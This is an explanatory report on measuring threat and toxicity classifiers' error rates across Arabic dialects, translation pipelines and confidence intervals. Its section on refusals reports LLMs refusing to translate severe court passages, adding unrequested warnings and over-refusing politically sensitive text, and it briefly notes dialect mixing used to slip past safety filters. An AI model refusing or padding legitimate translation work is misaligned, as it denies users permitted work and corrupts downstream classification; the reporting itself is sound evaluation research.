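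The fine-tuned classifier MARBERTv2 scored 0.95 on Macro-F1 overall and 0.85 on Moroccan Arabic. It made 143 errors on 4,810 test prompts. Zaghouani and colleagues report that it missed 79 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones. About 80% of the prompts in the dataset are unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the classifier mislabeled safe prompts more often than unsafe ones, flagging about 7% of the safe prompts and missing about 2% of the unsafe ones.

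The study does not give these counts for each dialect, but its other scores are enough to estimate them. Let *m* be the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier missed and *f* the share of safe prompts that it flagged. On Moroccan Arabic, its accuracy was 0.87, and so was the average of its recall on safe and unsafe prompts. In the full dataset, 27% of the Moroccan prompts are safe. This gives two equations:

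0.73*m* + 0.27*f* = 0.13

(*m* + *f*) / 2 = 0.13

The only solution is *m* = *f* = 0.13. The same calculation gives much lower rates for MSA, where accuracy was 0.98, average recall was 0.97 and 16% of prompts were safe.

| Estimated rate | Moroccan | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 13% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 13% | 2% |

The published scores are rounded, so each Moroccan rate could be about three points higher or lower, and each MSA rate about two. Even so, the classifier appears to have made both kinds of error more often on Moroccan prompts.

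MSA is a better comparison for Moroccan than Egyptian is. All the safe prompts in Moroccan and MSA concern self-harm, violence or harassment, so the classifier had to tell harmful questions about violence from harmless ones. All the safe prompts in Egyptian, Algerian and Palestinian Arabic concern adult content, so a classifier could label every prompt about violence "unsafe" and always be right. The comparison with MSA is still not quite fair, because a third of the MSA prompts are unsafe requests for adult content, which the classifier recognised easily, and Moroccan has none.

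The missing category may also have artificially lowered the classifier's Macro-F1 on Moroccan when it had to name the kind of harm. It scored 0.69 on Moroccan and 0.80 on Algerian, although its accuracy was 0.81 on both. If the Moroccan score counts the absent adult-content category as zero, an average of about 0.80 on the other six would produce 0.69. The classifier most often confused harassment and harming others, the two categories closest to threats.

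The study breaks down results by dialect only for MARBERTv2, so it cannot show whether the four prompted LLMs also did worse on the Moroccan dialect. The same method can be used to estimate their overall error rates. Zaghouani and colleagues tested each LLM with and without a tag naming the prompt's dialect.

| LLM | No tag: false positives / false negatives | Dialect tag: false positives / false negatives | Macro-F1, no tag / tag |
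|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar (9B) | 51% / 7% | 46% / 10% | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Jais-2 (8B) | 38% / 12% | 29% / 15% | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 30% / 16% | 37% / 13% | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 39% / 13% | 57% / 7% | 0.74 / 0.70 |

By these estimates, the LLMs flagged between 29% and 57% of the safe prompts. The examples in their instructions may have encouraged this. Each LLM saw two examples from each of seven categories, and three of the categories contain only unsafe prompts, so at least six of the 14 examples were unsafe. If the researchers drew the examples at random within each category, about 12 would have been unsafe.

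The estimated error rates suggest that the tag mattered, although it hardly changed Macro-F1 for three of the four models and the study concludes that it made little difference. With the tag, Qwen and Llama flagged more safe prompts and missed fewer unsafe ones, while Jais-2 and Fanar flagged fewer safe prompts and missed more unsafe ones.

Zaghouani and colleagues also used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether chatbots had given safe answers to the Arabic prompts. It agreed with a human annotator on 77.7% of 242 answers and tended to miss unsafe ones. So LLMs judging Arabic do not always flag too much, as the small LLMs did.

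### Opposite errors on Arabic sexism

GPT-5.6 Terra is the most recent large model with published results on several Arabic dialects. False positives made up 71–86% of its errors on MuDAS, depending on the test set, compared with 42–58% for the two fine-tuned classifiers, MARBERT and AraBERT.

On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged an average of 206 comments per run, about 27% of those the majority considered harmless. It missed an average of 64 sexist comments, about 11%. AraBERT's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 16% of harmless comments and missed roughly 27% of sexist ones. The models' Macro-F1 scores were similar, at 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.77 for AraBERT. If used for moderation, however, GPT-5.6 Terra would remove more harmless comments, while AraBERT would leave more sexist ones online.

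Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted many of the errors by topic. Of the 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged, 35 gave religious advice or instructions about modesty. One told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had labelled 23 of these 35 as not sexist. Another 22 of the 89 were neutral discussions of money, law or the roles of men and women.

The fine-tuned classifiers more often missed sexism that contained no open insult. Of 73 sexist comments that both classifiers missed and GPT-5.6 Terra caught, 21 were longer comments that included a generalisation about women, and 20 prescribed roles for women, such as obeying their husbands. One person sorted the comments, and only those that a model had misjudged, so the counts show which topics the errors fell on but not how often the models misjudge each topic.

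A threat detector could fail in similar ways. A fine-tuned classifier might miss a threat that contains no violent word, and an LLM might flag a preacher's warning about hell. The results on sexism don't show that either error occurs with threats, but the test should include both kinds of text.

The smaller Arabic LLMs flagged even more comments as sexist. On the combined test set, they flagged 27–52% of the comments that all three annotators had considered harmless. Fanar labelled 2.26 times as many Egyptian comments sexist as the annotators did by majority vote. Even if it had caught every sexist comment, it would have wrongly flagged about two thirds of the non-sexist ones.

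However, MuDAS compares dialects by Macro-F1, not by the two error rates. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.84 on Moroccan, 0.78 on Saudi and 0.74 on Egyptian. The four Arabic LLMs also did worst on Egyptian, scoring 0.09 to 0.17 below their average on the other two dialects. MARBERT and AraBERT showed no statistically clear gap.

This is almost the reverse of the result in ArabicDialectSafety, where Moroccan was the hardest variety and Egyptian one of the easiest. The two studies used different labels, texts and models. An evaluator can't assume that the same dialect will always be the hardest.

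### Toxicity scores across 60 varieties

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* covers far more varieties, with 60 from ten groups of related languages. Nine of the 60 are varieties of Arabic. Faisal and colleagues took 380 English statements from ToxiGen, a dataset about hostility towards minority groups, and converted them into the other varieties, mostly by machine translation. Five LLMs then scored each version from 1 (harmless) to 5. The highest score covered threats, incitement to violence and severe hate speech, so the results don't show how the models judged threats alone.

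The researchers counted how often a model's score fell in another variety for statements it had scored 4 or 5 in English, and how often it rose for those it had scored 1 or 2. These are the results for Arabic, with the dialect figures averaged over eight dialects.

| Model | Toxic in English, lower score: MSA / dialects | Harmless in English, higher score: MSA / dialects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% / 53% | 1% / 3% |
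| Mistral Nemo | 75% / 81% | 5% / 9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 35% / 35% | 14% / 26% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 42% / 49% | 10% / 26% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 42% / 48% | 12% / 21% |

All five models raised the scores of harmless statements more often in dialect than in MSA. The difference was 16 percentage points for Qwen and two for GPT-4.1. Four of the five also lowered the scores of toxic statements more often in dialect.

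The percentages compare each score with the model's own English score, not with a human label, so they are not error rates. If a model scored a harmless statement 4 in English and 2 in Moroccan, this would count as a fall in toxicity even though the Moroccan score was more accurate. Falls are also more likely because a statement scored 5 in English, the top of the scale, can't go any higher. GPT-4.1 gave lower scores to 48% of the toxic statements after software rewrote them in other varieties of English, compared with 43% for MSA.

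GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the five models across languages but the furthest from the human labels overall. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with those labels, it scored 66 on standard English, 58 on MSA and 56 on Moroccan, its lowest score among the Arabic varieties. Mistral Nemo, by contrast, did better on Moroccan than on MSA, scoring 70 on English, 63 on Moroccan and 60 on MSA. For both models, the difference between English and Arabic was larger than the differences within Arabic.

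Some of these gaps may come from the translations. Two bilingual annotators gave similar average ratings to 100 English statements and 100 Bengali translations, 2.51 and 2.46 out of 5, but the study reports no such check for Arabic. Missing answers are another problem, since Mistral Nemo gave a valid score for only 82% of the Arabic texts and Gemma for 84%. Gemma gave valid scores in all 60 varieties for just 13 of the 380 statements, so its consistency score is based on those 13.

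### Evidence from African-American English

Research on English dialects provides some of the clearest evidence that a dialect can increase false positives. African-American English, spoken by many Black Americans, has its own grammar. For example, "he be working late" means that he often works late.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in both African-American and standard American English, keeping the content the same. He asked 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each message was toxic. Eighteen labeled the African-American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap was nine percentage points. All 19 also found more anger in those versions, by 15 points on average.

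Only the dialect differs within each pair, so the models' answers must have depended on it. Without reference labels, though, the experiment can't show how many of the extra "toxic" answers were wrong. It also used only twenty pairs, and running each one 50 times doesn't make them more varied. Törnberg left out refusals and other unusable replies, which made up 20–25% of the answers from the three Gemini models across all the questions in this experiment. If those models refused more often in one dialect, the published gap would be too large or too small.

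*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports error rates on 875 tweets from Los Angeles that people labeled for emotion. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets in general American English and 60% of those with strong African-American dialect features. The false positive rates of GPT and BERT-based models also more than doubled. Only African-American annotators who knew the dialect decided the labels for the strongly dialectal tweets, so differences between annotator groups could explain some of the gap. The study also measured anger rather than threat, but a model that wrongly detects anger in ordinary dialect could plausibly wrongly detect threats there too.

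The bias can pass from an LLM to a smaller classifier. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate-speech datasets and trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had a higher false positive rate on African-American tweets than on tweets in standard American English. Anyone who uses an LLM to label Arabic training data should test the resulting classifier for the same bias.

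Okpala and Cheng also found that telling the LLM about the dialect increased the share of African-American tweets it labelled as hateful or offensive. In contrast, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) found that human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African-American English. Adding "this message is in Moroccan Arabic" to a prompt may increase false positives, as the dialect tag appears to have done for Llama and Qwen. The evaluator should test the prompt with and without this information.

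*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that, in hate-speech detection, dialect features changed the models' labels more often than explicit statements of who was speaking. Removing names and profiles from messages would therefore not fully hide the writer's background from the model.

The same study found larger models more robust. But *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested five models on general tasks in 25 languages and found that greater size did not directly make judgments more consistent across languages, so an evaluator who switches to a larger model still has to repeat the test.

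### Code-switching, Arabizi and script

Published evidence is scarcest for mixed-language and Latin-script Arabic. None of the studies above gives separate error rates for Arabizi or code-switched text. Zaghouani and colleagues warn that people can mix dialects to get past safety filters, but acknowledge that their dataset may not capture code-switching. No published study appears to have tested the leading LLMs of 2026 on threats in Arabic dialects, in either script.

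An evaluator therefore has to measure these effects directly. Native speakers can write the same message in four versions, so that script and language mixing vary independently. The example is the Moroccan threat from the test grid, "I'm going to burn your car tonight".

| | Moroccan only | Moroccan and French |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | غادي نحرق ليك الطوموبيل هاد الليلة | غادي نحرق ليك الطوموبيل ce soir |
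| Latin script | *ghadi n7re9 lik tomobil had lila* | *ghadi n7re9 lik tomobil ce soir* |

If the model flags both versions in Arabic script and misses both in Latin script, the script is the likely problem. If it misses only the Latin-script version with French, the likely problem is the combination of Latin script and French. One message is weak evidence, so the test needs many such sets, including sets of harmless messages with similar words. A model that flags anything it can't interpret would score well on the threats but badly on the harmless messages.

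Tests in Arabizi also need several spellings of each message, since writers could type "I burn" as *n7re9*, *nhre9* or *n7req*. The evaluator should collect spellings from different native speakers and count how often the model's answer changes between them. If the model catches the threat in one spelling and misses it in another, an average over all spellings will describe its performance better than the result for any single spelling.

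Matched versions can sound unnatural because people choose their words partly based on the script and language they are writing in. Evaluators should therefore report results on matched versions beside results on messages that people actually posted in Arabizi or mixed language.

### Which results show a gap in error rates

The main results compare different things, and none has a separate label for threats.

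| Study | Label | Varieties compared | Models | Direction and size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaghouani and colleagues | Unsafe chatbot prompt | Moroccan and MSA | Fine-tuned MARBERTv2 | More of both errors on Moroccan: an estimated 13% against 4% false positives, and 13% against 2% false negatives |
| Bazaid and Zubiaga | Sexism | Egyptian, compared with Saudi and Moroccan | GPT-5.6 Terra and four Arabic LLMs | Lower Macro-F1 on Egyptian, by 0.07 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.09–0.17 for the others; direction by dialect not given |
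| Faisal and colleagues | Toxicity from 1 to 5 | Eight Arabic dialects and MSA, translated from English | GPT-4.1 and four smaller LLMs | Harmless statements got higher scores more often in dialect, by 2–16 points |
| Törnberg | Toxic or not | African-American and standard American English | 19 LLMs | More "toxic" answers for African-American English from 18 models; 9 points on average |
| *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* | Anger | African-American and general American English | SpanEmo | More false positives on African-American English: 60% against 25% |
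| Okpala and Cheng | Hate speech and related labels | African-American and standard American English | Classifiers trained on LLM labels | Higher false positive rate on African-American English |

The last two studies measured false positive rates in both varieties, so they provide direct evidence that error rates differ, though only for English. ArabicDialectSafety provides evidence of a difference for Moroccan Arabic, but its rates are estimated from rounded scores and cover only one classifier.

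Törnberg's experiment and the 60-variety study show that models score comparable texts differently when the dialect changes, but neither shows how much more often the models are wrong. MuDAS shows that overall scores differ between dialects, but its strong evidence about the direction of errors comes mainly from comparing models rather than dialects.

These results are still a reason to include many harmless dialectal texts in a threat test, because several studies found that dialect raised false alarms. They are also a reason to include enough Moroccan threats to detect an increase in misses. They don't show how large a gap to expect for threats.

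## Testing systems that translate first

An operator with a good English classifier may prefer to translate every message into English and judge the translation. A translate-then-classify system usually works in five steps:

1. It identifies the language and may convert Arabizi into Arabic script.
2. A translation program or an LLM writes an English version.
3. If the operator has built such a check, the system confirms that it received a translation and not a refusal.
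4. An English classifier scores the translation, and the cut-off turns the score into a label.
5. A reviewer may read the English text, sometimes with the original beside it.

A wrong final label can come from any of these steps, so the evaluator has to test the translator as well as the classifier.

### Where the meaning can change

In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had native speakers mark the errors that six LLMs made when translating television dialogue in seven Arabic dialects. Depending on the dialect, 68–92% of the errors in the English translations were errors of meaning, such as wrong words, omissions or confused pronouns. In Egyptian, another 24% concerned what the speaker was doing with the words, such as warning or addressing someone.

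The examples below come from that study and two others. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation* (Yakhni and Chehab, 2025) covers Lebanese Arabic, and *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020) examines online translations of Arabic book reviews.

| What changes | Correct meaning | Machine translation | Risk for a threat detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect word read as MSA | Two pairs of women's socks | "Two girly yellow and red drinks" | A harmless dialect word could acquire a violent meaning, or a violent one a harmless meaning |
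| Proverb taken literally | You won't get lucky every time | "and the jar doesn't stay safe every time" | A veiled warning disappears |
| Idiom taken literally | The book is very funny | "his blood book is very light" | Praise gains a violent word |
| Person addressed | Why are you wearing those clothes? | "why is he wearing this jacket?" | The target changes |
| Emphasis | *Wallah*, "by God", used for emphasis | "God willing" | A firm intention sounds like a hope |
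| Hostility added | Unemployed people | "you crazy ones" | An insult appears |
| Text left untranslated | Yes, thank God | "Ayou al-hamd lillah" | The English classifier can't interpret it |

Magdy and colleagues' annotators marked 6,113 errors, of which 4.7% were proverbs and metaphors translated literally, 4.4% were wrong pronouns, and 4.0% were dialect words read as Modern Standard Arabic. These are shares of errors in both translation directions, so they don't show how many messages a system would mistranslate.

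None of the three studies counts lost negations separately, but losing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Lebanese speakers use *ma rah* for "will not", so a translator that drops *ma* turns "I won't hurt you" into "I will hurt you". Egyptian speakers can put one part of a negation before the verb and the other after it, as Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2015) note in *How Translation Alters Sentiment*. A translation test should therefore include threats paired with their negations in each dialect.

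Arabizi adds a conversion step, which introduces its own errors. Yakhni and Chehab took test sentences from podcast transcripts in Arabizi, converted them to Arabic script with an online tool and corrected the result by hand. Nobody makes those corrections in a live system, so the evaluator should test it on Arabizi as people typed it.

Current LLMs often translate simple dialect sentences well. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, found that most of the models they tested could translate Arabic dialects into high-quality English. But the test set was MADAR, a public collection of travel phrases that the models may have seen in training.

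Travel phrases are also a poor guide to how people threaten each other. Yakhni and Chehab tested Aya 23, a model with eight billion parameters, on 500 news sentences that translators had put into Lebanese and on 70 sentences from a Lebanese podcast. An automatic metric scored the model's translations 85.5 on the news and 68.7 on the podcast. The two sets also differ in topic, so the podcast's more natural dialect may not account for the whole drop. Even so, an evaluator who tested a translation model only on translated news would probably overrate it.

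### Meta's comparison in 17 languages

In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Bell, Sánchez and colleagues at Meta tested whether translation helps despite these errors, using ten toxicity benchmarks covering 17 languages. They compared classifiers run on the original text with English-capable classifiers run on a translation by GPT-4o or one of four other systems. They measured AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a classifier scores a toxic text higher than a harmless one.

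Sixteen of the languages had a classifier that could process the language but was trained on a different kind of data from the test. The best system that translated first beat the best such classifier in 13 of the 16. Seven languages had a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test, and translation did better in only three of those.

| Language | AUC, original text | AUC, translation |
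|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The table shows six of the 16 languages, with classifiers tested outside their training domain. Translation scored higher in 13 of the 16. In four of those 13 (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both systems scored below 0.5, so both ranked texts worse than chance. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hebrew and Hindi, where translation did not score higher. In the other ten languages, translation scored higher in all but Levantine Arabic.

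The researchers picked the best systems after seeing the results, and they had more combinations of translator and classifier to choose from on the translated side. That should have favoured translation, but it still scored slightly lower on Arabic. The score of 0.89 shows that translation preserved most of the difference between toxic and harmless tweets. The benchmark contained only Levantine tweets, so the result may not hold for Moroccan or Gulf Arabic.

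Bell and colleagues then kept the two classifiers the same and found that the advantage of translating first grew with the quality of the translations and the amount of online text in the language. Translation systems have more to learn from when a language has plenty of text, and a better translation preserves more of the original meaning for the English classifier. The researchers warn that translating everything could therefore raise a company's average score while leaving its worst-served languages further behind. The pattern had exceptions, including Amharic, which had the least online text of the 17 languages but whose best translated system scored 0.99.

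The same could happen between Arabic dialects. Magdy and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by this formula:

score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words), with a minimum of 0

A minor error carries a penalty of 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25, so one major error in a ten-word sentence gives a score of 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's English translations averaged 79 for Palestinian, 70 for Moroccan and 64 for Mauritanian. Different native speakers marked each dialect, so some of that gap may come from stricter marking.

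Bell and colleagues report no false positive or false negative rates. AUC depends only on how a system ranks the texts, not on any cut-off. If translation raised every score by 0.1, AUC would stay the same, but more harmless messages would score above a cut-off of 0.5. The benchmarks have labels for toxicity, hate or abuse, but no separate label for threats.

The study also used an LLM as the judge and scored it by accuracy because it gave only a label. Translation improved its accuracy slightly overall and in six of the seven languages with the least text. But the LLM was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which is too small and old to show whether translation would help a leading model of late 2026.

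### Refusals and added warnings

An LLM may refuse to translate a violent message. If the system passes the refusal ("I can't help with that") to the classifier as the translation, the classifier will probably label it harmless and miss the threat.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, had five open models translate severe passages from Swiss criminal rulings. Llama 3.3 refused 6.4% of the requests and GPT-OSS 7.0%, while the other three refused at most 0.2%. Gemma 4, one of those three, added a warning to 26.5% of its translations, and to 41% of those into English. In a system that translates first, the classifier would judge that warning along with the message. The passages were mostly about sexual offences and none was in Arabic, so the rates for short Arabic threats could be quite different.

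The operator's instructions can make refusals more common. Evaluators want translations to keep the original's swearing and violence. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), guidelines that asked for this raised the small Llama 3.1's refusal rate to as much as 8% on some sets of user posts. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that two models also refused more often when the instruction was in the source language than when it was in the target language. About 27% of the variation in refusals was random, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Evaluators therefore need to run each message more than once to measure the refusal rate.

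Leaving out messages the translator refused to translate could distort the sample. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied a related task, in which LLMs were asked to rewrite hateful text politely. The models refused disproportionately often when the text concerned nationality, religion or political ideology. If translators do the same, a test without the refused messages will contain too few political and sectarian threats.

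Software that looks for refusals misses some and wrongly flags other outputs. The safety-classifier paper *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an English keyword check missed a refusal in Swahili, which then entered the data under a harmless label. When people checked a sample of the Levantine outputs that Bell and colleagues' detector had marked as refusals, only 40% were refusals. A native speaker should therefore check a sample of both the supposed refusals and the supposed translations.

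Further training on translation examples can reduce refusals. Bell and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 this way, and its refusal rate fell in all 17 languages. Toxicity detection improved in 11 of them, mostly those with plenty of online text.

### A 2026 comparison on Urdu

The closest recent comparison of originals with translations covers hate speech in Urdu. Like Arabic, Urdu can be written in Latin script and is often mixed with English. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five LLMs label about 4,500 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, translate the posts into English, and then label the translations.

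| Model | Label changed after translation | Flagged only in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 31.6% | 9.9% |

Kara-Isitt and colleagues describe the last column as harm that the models missed in Urdu, but they calculated it without human labels. Some of these posts may have been harmless and flagged only because of the translation. The other changes include posts that the model flagged only in the original and posts that moved between "hateful" and "offensive". The study counted threats as hate, so it can't show how translation affected the models' judgments of threats in particular.

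The choice of translator also affected the labels. On a subset of 125 posts, the three larger models changed 10–14% of their labels when they judged their own translations, 12–15% when they judged Google's, and 19–25% when they judged those from NLLB-200, an older open translation model. An evaluator who replaces the translator has to repeat the test, even if the classifier stays the same.

Posts in Latin script and posts that mixed Urdu with English had the fewest changed labels. That is weak evidence that translation is safer for Arabizi, because each result came from a single dataset, and the mixed-language dataset was labeled for emotion. A label can also stay the same because the model was wrong both times.

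### Reviewers who read only the translation

English classifiers are relatively mature, and translating messages first also has good practical advantages. The operator maintains only one classifier and one cut-off, and can start immediately even without labelled Moroccan messages. Reviewers who know no Arabic can also read the translations and overrule the classifier when it flags an obvious joke.

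For toxicity, Bell and colleagues' results support the argument about English classifiers in many languages, but not in Levantine Arabic. The argument about reviewers is weaker, because someone who reads only English can catch the classifier's mistakes but usually not the translator's. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a fluent translation such as "hurt them" that the original was a greeting.

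In the 2017 arrest over the "good morning" post, Facebook's software mistranslated the post and the police acted on the translation without checking it. Magid reports that officers connected the false translation with the bulldozer in the photograph, because attackers had used such vehicles before. The photograph made the wrong caption more believable, though it would have looked ordinary beside the correct one. The officers realised their mistake only while questioning the man.

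According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), the police would neither confirm nor deny the further details in Haaretz's report. One of the explanations that Language Log readers proposed for the mistranslation fits the English output well: without one of its letters, the caption becomes يصبهم, which can mean "hurt them".

Better software might have prevented the mistranslation, but requiring an Arabic speaker to read the original before any arrest would probably have prevented the arrest despite it. An evaluator should therefore test the reviewers too, by giving them messages the software is known to mistranslate and counting how many of the errors they catch with and without a native speaker's help.

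### Judging three versions of the same message

An evaluator can find out which stage causes the errors by having the system judge each message in the original, in a professional translation and in a machine translation. Mohammad and colleagues used this design to study sentiment in about 1,200 Levantine posts. People and software each labelled the original posts and both English versions as positive, negative or neutral.

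Professional and machine translation both changed the sentiment, often from positive or negative to neutral. Some features of the machine translations misled human readers but did not seem to affect the English sentiment system, which did about as well on translations as an Arabic system did on the originals. The study used translation software from 2015 and had no threat label, but it shows that even a professional translation can change how people read a message.

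For a threat test, the three versions need some controls:

- **Professional translation.** The translators should know the dialect and work directly from it. Magdy and colleagues' translators went through MSA first, which could remove a dialect's tone. The translators should not see the threat labels, and a second translator should check that they kept the force and any ambiguity of the original.
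- **Machine translation.** It should come from the translator that the real system uses. The evaluator should keep any refusals and added warnings, because the real classifier would receive them too.
- **Judging.** The same model, definition and cut-off should apply to all three versions. If the real classifier reads only English, a different model has to judge the originals, and any difference could then come from the change of model.
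- **Human labels.** Native speakers should label the originals. Separate groups of English readers should label the two translations, without seeing the original or the other version.

A model asked to judge the original text may translate it first without being told to. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, found that an LLM often did this and scored lower as a result. The evaluator should therefore read a sample of full replies before assuming that the model judged the original directly.

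### An example with 500 harmless messages

In this invented example, native speakers agree that 500 Levantine messages contain no threat. An LLM judges all three versions of each message with the same prompt.

| Version | Messages flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 4% |
| Professional translation | 15 | 3% |
| Machine translation | 60 | 12% |

Machine translation would triple the false positive rate, from 4% to 12%. On 100,000 similar harmless messages, the system would flag about 8,000 more than if it judged the originals.

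The most informative comparison is between the two translations. Both are in English, the same model judged them, and the difference of 45 flags is too large to be chance, so it must come from their wording. English itself is not the problem, because the model flagged only 15 of the professional translations.

The difference between 20 and 15 is much harder to interpret. It could be chance, the model may judge English slightly better than Levantine, or the translators may have made the messages clearer. If they translated *to'oborni* (literally "may you bury me") as "darling", they removed the expression that could have misled the model. The professional translation is therefore a useful comparison, but it doesn't show how a perfect machine translation would perform.

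The totals also don't show which messages the model flagged. Suppose it flagged 12 messages in both translations, 48 only in the machine translation and 3 only in the professional one. The evaluator can look at how the English readers labelled those 48 machine translations.

| English readers' label for the machine translation | Messages | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 36 | The translator made a harmless message threatening |
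| Not a threat | 12 | The model overreacted to the translation's wording |

In this case the operator should improve or replace the translator first, since a better classifier would still flag most of those 36 translations. Bilingual annotators can then compare the 36 with the originals and record whether the translator mistranslated a dialect word, translated an idiom literally or dropped a negation. They should also check the other 12, because Mohammad and colleagues' results suggest that garbled English can mislead human readers.

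All 500 messages are harmless, so the example can't show how many threats each version would miss. Machine translation might soften real threats or make them easier to detect. The evaluator needs a second set of messages, made up of threats, before deciding whether to translate.

The example also covers only one variety. To find out whether translation widens the gap between varieties, the evaluator has to repeat the test with comparable messages in other varieties. If machine translation raised the false positive rate from 4% to 12% on Levantine and from 4% to 5% on MSA, it would have created a gap of seven percentage points that did not exist when the model judged the originals.

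## Calculating the gap in error rates

Once the system has classified every text, the evaluator can count its errors in each language or dialect and calculate the gap. It is harder to find out whether chance or wrong reference labels could have produced that gap.

### Differences and ratios

An evaluator can express the error disparity in false positive rates (FPR) between, say, Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic in two ways:

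difference = FPR(Moroccan) − FPR(Egyptian)

ratio = FPR(Moroccan) / FPR(Egyptian)

The formulas for false negative rates (FNR) are the same. Each measure can mislead on its own, as these invented rates show.

| Moroccan FPR | Egyptian FPR | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 2 points | 3 |
| 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.02 points | 3 |
| 42% | 40% | 2 points | 1.05 |

If harmless Moroccan posts are flagged at three times the rate of harmless Egyptian posts, that could mean 20,000 extra false alarms per million Moroccan posts or only 200. With a difference of two percentage points, Moroccans could face triple the Egyptians' risk of a false alarm or almost the same risk.

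Ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. If the system wrongly flags 12 of 400 Moroccan texts and 4 of 400 Egyptian ones, the ratio is 3. With only 2 Egyptian errors it would be 6, and with none it would be undefined. The ratio depends on whether the evaluator counts misses or catches. If the system misses 20% of threats in one dialect and 10% in another, the ratio of misses is 2, but the ratio of catches, 80% to 90%, is 0.89. Reports should therefore give the difference, the ratio and the raw counts.

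*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) connects both measures to harm. If a platform suspends every flagged account for seven days, a harmless Moroccan post leads on average to 7 × 0.02 = 0.14 more days of suspension than a harmless Egyptian post. The ratio means that the Moroccan post is three times as likely to lead to a suspension.

### Why overall scores cannot replace the two rates

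Accuracy, the share of all texts the system labels correctly, can be the same for two varieties even when the errors are very different. In this invented example, each variety has 100 threats and 900 non-threats.

| | Variety 1 | Variety 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats missed | 40 | 5 |
| Non-threats flagged | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 5% |

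Accuracy is even less informative when threats are rare. If one post in 1,000 is a threat, a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

Macro-F1 can also be equal when the error rates are far apart, as with the two invented systems at the start. The same is true of AUC, because it does not depend on the cut-off. A well-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) recounts that its AUC was equal for black and white defendants, but that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a "high risk" label.

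Dividing the number of texts a system flags by the number flagged in the reference labels is a quick check on whether it flags too many or too few. On the sexism dataset MuDAS, Bazaid and Zubiaga found ratios of 0.91–1.10 for the fine-tuned classifiers and 1.14–1.49 for GPT-5.6 Terra. False positives and false negatives cancel out in this ratio, so a system with a ratio near 1 can still make many errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an LLM judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors shifted its overall rate by only four percentage points.

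### An interval for each rate and for the difference

Suppose a system wrongly flags 4 of 400 harmless Egyptian texts (1%) and 12 of 400 harmless Moroccan ones (3%). Another sample of texts would give slightly different rates, so each rate needs a confidence interval. If we drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The usual formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when errors are few. If the system flagged none of the 400 texts, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator were certain that it never errs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that these intervals were usually too narrow. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

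[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For no errors in 400 texts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 1%. For the example it gives:

| | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 4 of 400 | 1% | 0.4–2.5% |
| Moroccan | 12 of 400 | 3% | 1.7–5.2% |

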